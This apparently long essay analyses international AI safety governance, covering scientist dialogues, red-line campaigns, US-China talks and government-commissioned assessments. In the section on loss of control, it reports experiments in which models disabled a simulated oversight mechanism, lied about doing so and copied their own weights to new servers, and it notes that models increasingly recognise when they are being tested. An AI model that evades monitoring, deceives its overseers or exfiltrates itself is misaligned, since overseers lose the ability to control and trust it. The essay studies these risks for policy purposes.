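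The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, and the four original conveners attended. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the Safe AI Forum and an Oxford institute as co-hosts. This time the participants were mainly worried about people misusing AI. They predicted that within a year, people or groups with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, and they expected biological misuse to follow. They wanted governments and developers to agree, in a legal compact, on capability levels that would trigger testing and a delayed release. They also said the US and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

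The London text does not contain the term "red line", and loss of control appears only near the end, among broader future risks. The emphasis may have changed for only this meeting. Rival governments may also find it easier to cooperate against terrorists and criminals, whom both fear, than to restrain their own companies.

Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) has the London statement in Chinese and English, with some differences between the two. The English version puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The two versions also define non-state actors differently in a footnote, which could matter more because the discrepancy, though harmless in a scientists' statement, would cause trouble in a treaty. The Chinese version defines them as those acting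 without a government's authorisation, and the English one as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities. A private contractor who hacks for an intelligence agency might therefore count as a non-state actor in English but not in Chinese.

### The red line, from Beijing to the United Nations

On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable" red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations had signed by the launch. The campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, now lists more than 300 people and 90 organisations as signatories. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, both nonprofits, run the campaign.

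The table shows how strong the evidence is for each step in the idea's history.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford to Beijing | The same four conveners; a general request for red lines, then a list | Inferred |
| Beijing to Venice | The Venice signers refer to the Beijing statement by name | Documented |
| Venice to Shanghai | Concordia AI, whose head signed in Shanghai, noticed echoes of earlier statements | Inferred |
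| Beijing to the Global Call | The campaign cites the Beijing statement in its answers to common questions | Documented |
| Shanghai to the Global Call | Both ask for verifiable red lines, two months apart; several people signed both | Inferred |

The citation shows that the campaigners used the Beijing statement as support, but they may have got the idea elsewhere. They also cite the EU's AI Act, a UNESCO recommendation, promises AI companies made at the Seoul summit, and guidelines from 2018 that already included a duty to shut down any AI system people can no longer control. The OECD post also cites the Singapore Consensus. The Global Call might well have happened without IDAIS, though it would have been harder to claim that Chinese scientists supported it.

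At least 13 people who had signed an IDAIS statement also signed the Global Call, including all four conveners. This overlap explains how the idea could have spread, but it also means the two texts aren't independent endorsements of it.

The Beijing statement lists specific red lines, nearly all about what AI systems can do. The organisers of the later Global Call don't endorse any particular line and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. Their examples include some of the Beijing lines but also uses of AI such as mass surveillance, social scoring and lethal autonomous weapons. The Beijing list mostly restricts AI systems and the companies that make them, whereas a ban on mass surveillance would restrict governments. This is probably one reason Chinese and Western scientists could agree on the shorter Beijing list.

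Agreement has been harder to reach since the launch. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a late-2025 roundtable where participants discussed possible red lines in seven areas, from children's safety to military escalation, but did not fully agree on specific ones. The campaign believes the same six areas came up "independently" at each of its workshops. But it organised the workshops, so participants may have arrived with its examples in mind.

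The organisers had hoped that a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026 would help define the lines. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the US took part only at working level, and its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. In the written consultation before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

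### Topics that rivals can safely discuss

Two governments that fear losing control of AI may still have good reasons not to work together on it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers three technical risks of joint research: it could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. The paper concludes that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable topics for cooperation.

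Suppose American and Chinese researchers want to test whether a model can help someone design a pathogen. To write good questions together, they would have to tell each other which steps are hardest, and that information would also be useful to a weapons programme. They could more safely agree on a protocol that sets, for example, how many experts should grade the answers and what score should delay a release, and then write the questions separately. The London signers recommended something similar. They wanted the leading AI countries to develop their own capacity for such tests and to share information about cyber threats.

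Verification is also promising because a slowdown between countries, like the one in the two-company example, could last only if inspectors were likely enough to catch cheating. But an inspector who can confirm that a training run follows the rules may also learn how the run works, so the Venice signers wanted methods that protect privacy. Researchers still have to develop these methods.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) looked for areas where the two countries' views of risk and ways of governing AI already overlap. This is a good way to find topics that both sides will be willing to discuss, but it may miss the most valuable ones, because dialogue may be least needed where the two governments already agree.

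People who run or attend dialogues also wrote some of this research. Saad Siddiqui, a lead author of the study on rivals, works for the Safe AI Forum, and his co-author Robert Trager has signed several IDAIS statements. Another co-author, Scott Singer, convenes Track II dialogues, according to his biography in Singer and Munga (2026, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*). They know which conversations are possible in practice, but they are unlikely to conclude that rivals should stop talking.

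### The case for influence and the case against

Ya-Qin Zhang makes the strongest claim of influence. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the press release about the Venice meeting, he said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies. He is in a good position to know, but he also convened the meetings, and he did not name any policy.

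Access to officials is better documented, at least in China. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' press release. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Hinton met the city's Communist Party secretary, who sits on the national Politburo, and a vice minister of science and technology. The published accounts of the five meetings mention no comparable meetings with serving American officials. The Venice participants presented their proposals to policymakers, but the best known of those policymakers, Robinson, had left office long before.

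Chinese leaders now use some of the same vocabulary as the dialogues. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes President Xi Jinping calling in July for measures "to forestall loss of control". The institute campaigns for international restraint on AI and was looking for encouraging quotations. Xi could also have learned the phrase outside the dialogues. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who isn't on any of the first four IDAIS lists, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned publicly that July that self-improving AI could escape human control.

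Ideas from China may also have influenced the dialogues. In July 2024 Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed yellow lines as warnings before red lines. Two months later, the Venice signers, who included two of the laboratory's researchers, proposed early-warning thresholds. Western AI companies already had similar policies, which the signers mentioned, so Zhou's influence on them is only an inference. The following year the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for risks such as self-replication and deception, and tested 18 models against it. This is probably the most practical use so far of ideas like those in the IDAIS texts.

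The main argument against the dialogues' influence is that the same people keep agreeing with each other. The signer lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* contain 106 signatures from 58 people across the first four meetings. The share of signers who had signed an earlier statement rose from 46 percent in Beijing to 52 percent in Venice and 66 percent in Shanghai, the fourth meeting.

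However, a dialogue needs some of the same people to return. People who meet every year can learn whether the others keep confidences and what they can't say in public. Someone who has known a Chinese colleague for three years will also find it easier to call them during a crisis. Returning participants therefore make the channel more reliable, but they take places that could go to newcomers, who would make the dialogue's statements more representative.

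The participants also have no mandate to act for their governments. The Beijing signers could propose registration of AI models, but they couldn't carry it out on a government's behalf. Because a government gives up nothing by welcoming such a proposal, it may also use the scientists to display concern about safety. During the Shanghai meeting, China was preparing to host its flagship AI conference, where officials could show visitors that they cared about safety. The conference produced a global action plan with detailed safety proposals, but the organisers issued it in the conference's name, and Concordia AI found no clear way of implementing it. The official summaries of Hinton's meetings don't identify the risks discussed.

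China has also built institutions, which is harder to dismiss as show. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes one of them, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of leading institutions. At the Shanghai conference, an official publicly confirmed for the first time that the association had government support. The dialogues may have encouraged its founders, but other governments had been setting up AI safety institutes since 2023, and China had reason to want a counterpart.

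### The official US-China dialogue

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government can therefore want such talks mainly for reasons other than safety.

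On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. He said he wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", according to Sedensky (2026) in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Beijing had not said whether it accepted, although Sedensky's headline credits both countries with the proposal. Stanciuc also reported that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the talks.

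Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Afterwards, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China called dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

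The alert channel was modest at first. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes it as an open line between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff. Yang argues that the two governments were copying the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which suits weapons that a few states keep in known places. AI models spread through companies and users in many countries, so Yang would prefer something closer to disease surveillance. The criticism is fair, but a phone line could still help if a model from one country attacked the other's systems and the first country's government needed to explain quickly that it had not ordered the attack.

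In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described an agenda of assessing advanced models before deployment, keeping human oversight and sending rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). All three topics have close parallels in the IDAIS texts. The Venice signers had asked for incident reporting and safety checks before deployment, and human control had been a theme since the first meeting. The 2025 Shanghai workshop's focus on early warning and crisis coordination is even closer to the alert channel.

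We would expect this if the unofficial talks had prepared the official ones, but there are other explanations. The Hugging Face break-in gave both governments an obvious reason to want warnings about incidents. The US and China had also agreed in November 2024 that people, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so human control was already on their agenda. Bessent credited Trump with ordering the dialogue. Bessent and He Lifeng mainly negotiate about trade, and neither appears in the published accounts of IDAIS meetings, though those accounts do not name most of the officials.

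Ruwitch's report shows that many unofficial talks were under way a week before the summit, but their timing alone doesn't show that negotiators used them. Better evidence would be a negotiator who had attended one of the talks, or a briefing paper that took its proposals from one, but no such evidence is public so far. It is plausible that the talks helped, most likely by giving advisers on both sides a list of topics that the other side would discuss.

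The official talks also lack much of what the scientists recommended, including an international body and independent audits. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, and that the thresholds for sending one were unclear. The Venice statement calls for early-warning thresholds but does not set any.

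## Scientific assessments commissioned by governments

People who write a scientific assessment can address claims they disagree about. If half of them think AI might escape human control and the other half think the idea is far-fetched, they can all accept a sentence saying that experts disagree. Participants in a dialogue, by contrast, can publish only what all of them accept, and organisers who add a contested claim to an open letter lose signers.

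Scientific assessments commissioned by governments are subject to constraints that open letters are not. Governments set the subject and the audience, and the writers follow a stated method that includes citing evidence and sending drafts to outside reviewers. A reader who distrusts the writers can check a claim against its sources, which a one-sentence statement doesn't allow.

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also co-chairs the United Nations panel that published its own assessment in July 2026.

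### The International AI Safety Report

At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to support a shared review of the evidence on advanced AI. The UK government, which hosted the summit, commissioned Bengio to deliver it (UK government, 2025). British officials are helping to run the secretariat until the participating countries find it a long-term international home. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the work, including that the process be open and publicly known, subject to confidentiality and security classification.

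The International AI Safety Report came out in an interim version in May 2024 and in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) credit more than 100 experts with contributing to the latest edition, most of them as advisers or reviewers. A writing team of just over 30 people showed early drafts to specialists, then sent a consolidated draft to an advisory panel nominated by governments, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society.

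The reviewers had very different views of AI. The senior researchers included Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a critic of the extinction statement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft could comment on a draft about the risks of their own products. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were also senior advisers, so all four conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety helped with the assessment.

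Governments can't veto anything in the *International AI Safety Report*. The advisory panel "provided technical feedback only", and the writers accepted comments where they thought it appropriate. In 2025 some panel members were professors, while others, such as the Kenyan and Turkish nominees, worked in ministries. According to the UK government's page on the panel, members also promote the findings in their own countries. A government therefore sees the draft early and has someone at home who can explain it.

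The writers decide the report's final content. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) thanked the British government for agreeing that the writers should have "complete independence". The 2025 disclaimer gives Bengio "ultimate responsibility", so he could presumably settle a deadlock. It also states that the contents do not represent the views of the chair or any other individual. Being listed as a contributor is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than signing a statement, at least when the signer has read it.

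The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations and instead describes "challenges for policymakers", though these descriptions sometimes come close to recommendations. The 2026 edition says that managing loss of control "could require substantial advance preparation despite existing uncertainties", and a minister who believes this is unlikely to decide to do nothing.

The choice of subjects probably affects the frame more than any single sentence does. The 2025 edition has sections on 13 risks and the 2026 edition has eight. Bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the global divide in AI research no longer have their own sections, while risks to human autonomy now do. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier, where there is least evidence, and left broader concerns to others, including the UN panel.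 This division is sensible for someone who reads both assessments, but a minister who reads only the 2026 edition will find less about the data theft and concentrated power that worried Timnit Gebru and her co-authors.

### Loss of control in three editions

The wording on loss of control has changed since the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).

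| Edition | AI systems at the time | Expert opinion or future risk |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Broad agreement that they pose "no significant loss of control risk" | If the risk turns out to be large, resolving it could require fundamental progress in AI safety |
| January 2025 | Broad consensus that they lack the capabilities | Some experts think it implausible, some likely, and some fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention |
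| February 2026 | "Early signs of relevant capabilities", but not enough for loss of control | Some experts think it implausible, and others likely enough to deserve attention |

All three editions conclude that the AI systems of their time could not escape human control, but the reasons for that conclusion have become less reassuring. The 2026 edition cites an experiment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In another experiment, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. Models had also become better at recognising tests, so good results in safety tests were weaker evidence of safety than before.

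The summary of expert opinion became less precise over the same period. The 2025 version separated experts who thought loss of control likely from those who thought it improbable but severe. The 2026 version combines them into one group who consider it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention, which could include people who put the chance at 2 percent and people who put it at 80. The extinction statement had the same weakness, but an assessment has far more room to fix it.

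A long assessment also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025 and judges that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to cause loss of control. It came too early to include the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which doesn't meet its definition of loss of control (regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible) but which a minister preparing for such incidents would want to know about. After the 2025 edition was finished, OpenAI announced much better test results for a new model, and Bengio had to add a note. The team helped keep the assessment current by publishing two shorter updates before the 2026 edition.

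### The United States and the 2026 edition

In 2025 the American nominee on the advisory panel was Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. The 2026 list of "over 30 countries and international organisations" consists of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States is the only country on the 2025 list that is missing from the 2026 list.

When the edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment. American officials may have objected to the content, but the United States had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January, so they may simply have wanted fewer international commitments.

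The US government's refusal to endorse the assessment could not change the text, because no government has to approve it. American researchers helped write it, and American companies reviewed it. However, Chinese and European officials can no longer cite it as endorsed by the US government, which regulates most of the companies that build frontier AI.

### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has wider official backing and covers a much broader subject. The General Assembly created it in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The UN's record of that meeting, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, gives the vote as 117 to 2, with only Paraguay and the United States against. The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue, the UN meeting it informs, a "significant overreach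 of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian nominee had close links to a state-owned bank.

The members come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity. Two of them are American, despite their government's vote. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They first met in March and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers seven areas:

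- AI science and where it is heading
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The General Assembly limited the Panel to non-military matters, so the Panel's members don't discuss chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military, or lethal autonomous weapons, the subject of one of the largest AI open letters.

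Loss of control takes up one paragraph in a section on AI agents, but the wording is stronger than in the International AI Safety Report. The members write that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking" and that the gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They had five more months of evidence, which may explain some of the difference.

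At the launch, Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". According to the United Nations transcript, she explained that 40 scientists who have to agree will move towards the centre, so the result is "the minimum we all agree on". In their disclaimer, however, the members claim only a "broad consensus" and do not expect any member to endorse every point. A reader can't tell which findings all 40 accepted and which a few disputed.

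The Panel's agreement with the International AI Safety Report is not independent confirmation either. Besides Bengio, at least four members had contributed to the Report's 2025 edition: Hoda Heidari, Balaraman Ravindran, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, had been the UN's nominee on the Report's advisory panel.

The UN assessment is also going out of date. Its members reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI models, had risen from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. Ressa acknowledged at the launch that their figures only went up to May, which in this field already felt "like a while ago".

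### Why the Panel makes no recommendations

Several reporters at the launch asked why the Panel had not recommended anything, such as an international body to check new models. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the work and "pollute" the Panel's ability to provide evidence, as Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) reported. He argued that people distort facts when they mix them with preferences. Governments could discuss preferences at the Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week. Ressa added that an assessment without prescriptions can be used "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

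An AFP reporter objected that climate scientists had spent decades describing their problem without getting governments to solve it. Bengio replied that scientists can still campaign outside the Panel, as he and Ressa both do. They can, but campaigning weakens the separation he wants between the Panel's work and advocacy. He signed the Superintelligence Statement, so an official who opposes a ban already knows the co-chair's preferences and may suspect that they affected his choice of evidence.

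The members did not keep entirely to the rule. They wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is a recommendation, even if they don't name a law. Leaving out all such sentences would be difficult, because describing a danger and a measure that would reduce it comes close to recommending the measure.

### Is the Panel independent?

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the Panel had not shown that it was independent of companies or governments (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They stressed that they had no evidence of capture, but objected that readers had to take the Panel's independence on trust.

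They raised several separate problems.

- **Money.** The Panel thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but did not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions.
- **Personal interests.** There are no declarations of interests for individual members.
- **Disagreement.** The Panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, but the members presented mostly consensus.
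- **Evidence.** The members warned that developers test their own products, then relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them.
- **Priorities.** The members did not explain how they chose their topics. Tucker and colleagues thought that frontier AI and catastrophic risk got more attention than the harms of existing systems, in line with the research of some prominent members.

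The complaint about personal interests seems the strongest, and the Panel could easily address it. Its member list gives each person's country but not their employer, so readers can't tell from it who works for an AI company. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database.

The complaint about priorities is more debatable. Most of the seven areas concern applications, the economy, rights, culture or governance, and the members gave plenty of space to deepfakes, language gaps and child safety. But the critics are right that outsiders cannot tell how the members set priorities.

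The Panel doesn't seem to have published a reply. The closest thing to one is in its preliminary report, which says that each member has promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source, and that drafting staff answer to the Panel on content. The promise doesn't cover company shares or research grants. In February the British representative asked the members to agree on a procedure for handling evidence and differences of opinion, and to publish it. The researchers in Umeå were still asking for this in July.

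The critics disclosed connections of their own. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN body that proposed the Panel, and the website that published the criticism has also received money from the Omidyar Network.

### The comparison with climate assessments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science since 1988, is the usual model for such work. A UK government press release named it as an inspiration for the International AI Safety Report's principles. Both avoid prescribing policy. The important difference is that governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes a similar process for a large AI conference, explains that scientists can veto any change that does not reflect the scientific consensus.

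| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Appoint the members | Approve each line |
| Last word on the text | The writers, led by the chair | The 40 members | Governments, subject to the scientists' veto |
| What a government can do about a finding it dislikes | Withhold its support | Ignore it | Hold up the sentence |

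Line-by-line approval makes it hard for governments to disown the findings. A minister can't easily dismiss a sentence about rising temperatures as foreign propaganda after the minister's officials have accepted it. By contrast, the United States could drop out of the International AI Safety Report without saying which sentence it rejected.

When every government has to approve a text, the negotiation is slow and often painful. If each government had a 2 percent chance of objecting to any given sentence, independently of the others, the chance that nobody objects would be about 55 percent (0.98³⁰) with 30 governments and about 2 percent (0.98¹⁹³) with all 193 members of the UN. Real objections aren't independent, because countries with similar interests object to the same sentences, and negotiators can usually reword a sentence instead of deleting it. But a text that every government has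 to approve will still need far more rewriting than one that 30 writers control.

The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete a full set of reports. A cycle that long is less suitable for AI than for climate science, since the International AI Safety Report needed a correction within weeks. Bengio also cited the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary as a reason to keep governments away from the Panel's text.

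*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* warns that the need for consensus may also lead writers to leave out or play down extreme possibilities. This matters more for AI than for most subjects, because the most extreme possibility is the one experts argue about most. Ressa's remark about moving towards the centre shows that the problem remains even when governments are kept out of the drafting.

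The AI assessments could borrow one IPCC practice without giving governments a veto. The IPCC defines some of its terms as probabilities, so that "likely" means a chance of at least 66 percent. If the International AI Safety Report did the same for loss of control, it might show that its experts' estimates range from almost zero to more than half. Publishing that range would be embarrassing, but it would be more useful to a minister than phrases like "some experts" and "others".

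Researchers have also disagreed about what the AI assessments should cover. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for international rules, describes advice that the UN should cover benefits as well as risks, so that as many countries as possible would take part. Other researchers wanted to continue the International AI Safety Report with its focus on advanced AI. Governments ended up with both, so a country mainly worried about getting access to AI has a reason to read the UN's assessment, while an official who needs details about cyberattacks or loss of control will find more in the International AI Safety Report.

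### The Singapore Consensus

Experts who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree on what they need to find out. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference in Singapore and had more than 100 contributors from 11 countries. It is closer to a consensus statement than a full assessment, but it builds on the International AI Safety Report and quotes that report's sentence saying that current systems lack dangerous capabilities.

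They noted that experts disagree about the likelihood of loss of control, and argued that this disagreement showed a need for better ways to assess it. They wanted researchers to measure both whether AI systems can undermine human control and how often they do so against their developers' wishes. These are different quantities. For example, a model might be able to switch off its monitoring whenever it is ordered to, but do so without orders only once in 10,000 tasks. A test with 100 tasks would probably miss the behaviour, but a model given a million tasks a day would do it about 100 times a day.

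In Entman's terms, the problem is missing knowledge and the remedy is research. The 2015 open letter on research priorities used much the same frame and attracted a similarly broad group. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has contributors from the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety or security institutes, the EU's AI Office and an Indian ministry. Others include several people from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the organisation behind the extinction statement.

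A Chinese laboratory and a British institute can both accept a list of research questions because neither has to give anything up. Funders can also use such a list immediately, which they can't do with a sentence about extinction. But framing AI risk as a list of research questions assumes there is time to answer them. If the people who fear loss of control within a year or two are right, a minister who only funds better measurements will have done too little.

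### Signs of uptake

At the Forum for Cooperation on AI in July 2026, officials and researchers discussed that summer's summits. According to the Brookings summary, participants thought the risks raised at different international meetings now overlapped more, partly because of the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's work. The shared issues included disrupted labour markets, biosecurity, threats to individual autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. Some also thought the Panel had broadened the UN's discussion of AI from helping poorer countries build capacity to include safety and security.

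This is an informed opinion, but weak evidence of influence. The participants spoke anonymously, and the summary does not compare texts from before and after the assessments. The summer's cyberattacks would have put that risk on most agendas anyway. The summary does not list loss of control among the shared issues, though its list may be incomplete. If loss of control was not a shared issue, the assessments have mainly spread awareness of the risks that experts dispute least.

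Individual phrases are easier to trace. The International AI Safety Report uses "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting before the evidence is available and waiting until it may be too late. The UN Panel uses the same phrase and cites the report repeatedly. This shows that the idea moved from the report to the panel, but because Bengio leads both, it doesn't show that he persuaded anyone new.

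Laws are better evidence of an assessment's influence because people outside the assessment write them. Participants at the forum discussed California's SB 53, whose rules for reporting AI incidents draw partly on the International AI Safety Report. They also noted that the report's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks appears in Chinese AI law and guides work on tracking harms there. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers already take catastrophic risk seriously or will do so only after seeing evidence of AI that matches people at most tasks.

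## How governments adopt, change or reject the experts' framing

Many claims that an expert text influenced a government rest on timing. Scientists publish a warning, and a few weeks later a minister says something similar. Sometimes the warning did persuade the minister, but so much else was happening in AI in 2023 and 2026 that timing alone proves little.

### How to test a claim of influence

Under process tracing, a claim that a text on AI risk changed a government's policy needs evidence of four things:

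- The text came out before the change.
- The officials responsible had read it, or had heard about it from someone who had.
- Their words or actions moved in the direction its signers wanted.
- No other cause explains the change equally well.

Dates usually show the order of events, and quotations often show what officials have read, but ruling out other causes is much harder.

Political scientists use the term *hoop test* for a check that any true claim must pass. For example, the claim that a letter caused a minister's decision fails if the decision came first. Passing does little to support the claim, because many false claims also have the dates right. A *smoking gun* is evidence that we would rarely find unless the claim were true, such as a memo in which an official gives the letter as the reason for a decision. Officials seldom write such memos, so the lack of one is only weak evidence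 against the claim.

Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that a letter influenced a minister. If it did, there was an 80 percent chance that the minister would call a summit soon afterwards. If it didn't, there was still a 60 percent chance, because ChatGPT alone might have prompted one. A summit then raises our estimate to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57 percent. Now suppose we start again from 50 percent and look for a memo instead, which we would find 20 percent of the time if the letter mattered and 1 percent of the time if it didn't. Finding it would raise the estimate to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or 95 percent, while not finding it would lower the estimate only to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.99), or 45 percent. Most of the public evidence about AI statements is like the summit, which was likely even without the letter's influence, and very little is like the memo.

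### Britain and the extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement on 30 May 2023, and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded almost immediately. He expected reports of existential risk to worry people, and wanted them to know that the government was "looking very carefully at this". On 7 June the government announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

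Sunak clearly knew about the statement, and the summit came after it, but the statement can't have introduced him to the idea that AI could pose an existential threat. On 24 May he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's account of that meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. All three men signed the statement six days later.

ChatGPT is another possible reason governments acted on AI in 2023, and they would probably have done so even without the experts' signed statements. Italy's privacy regulator had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in the spring over its handling of personal data, and in April the British government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind such chatbots.

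The statement may still have made it easier for Sunak to talk about extinction in public. In a speech on 26 October, a few days before the summit, he quoted the whole sentence. He also told people not to lose sleep over the risk for now, and said Britain would not rush to regulate. He accepted the problem the experts had described, but treated it as distant and chose research and diplomacy as the remedy. None of this contradicted the signers, who hadn't specified a remedy.

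Appointments may have mattered more than the statement did. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead its taskforce. He had published an essay in April arguing that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI". Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano later joined the advisory board of the taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute. Haas expected experts to have lasting influence only if they held positions like these.

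### The sentence in Brussels and New York

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also quoted the sentence in full in her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She attributed it to hundreds of AI developers, academics and experts. The quotation is conclusive evidence that the statement influenced what she said.

Von der Leyen's quotation of the statement is poor evidence that it influenced the Commission's policy. The Commission had proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in April 2021, two years before anyone signed the statement. The statement is also easy to quote because it proposes no remedy, so a politician can use it to support almost any policy. In the same speech, von der Leyen suggested a global panel modelled on the climate panel, which the signers had not asked for. She also offered European start-ups the use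 of public supercomputers to train their models, which would, if anything, speed up AI development.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went further than the signers. On 12 June 2023 he told reporters that experts had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war", a claim made in the center's press release but not in the statement. He also welcomed the idea of an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. OpenAI's leaders had proposed something very similar on 22 May, but the statement didn't mention it.

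### The Bletchley Declaration

At the Bletchley summit on 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed on a declaration. They began the text with AI's opportunities, then warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The text does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". The governments weakened the experts' wording, but both the United States and China accepted the declaration, which no open letter had achieved.

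The first International Dialogue on AI Safety deserves little credit for this, because its participants released their statement only the day before, after diplomats had been negotiating for weeks. Some of the participants may have advised governments earlier, however.

The governments at Bletchley wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". EU legislators then used the same words in a recital to the AI Act, an explanatory passage that helps courts and officials interpret the binding articles. In 2025 a code of practice for companies that fall under the Act listed loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. This path from a diplomatic text to duties that companies have accepted is documented, but most of the earlier path, from the experts to the diplomats, is not public.

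### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

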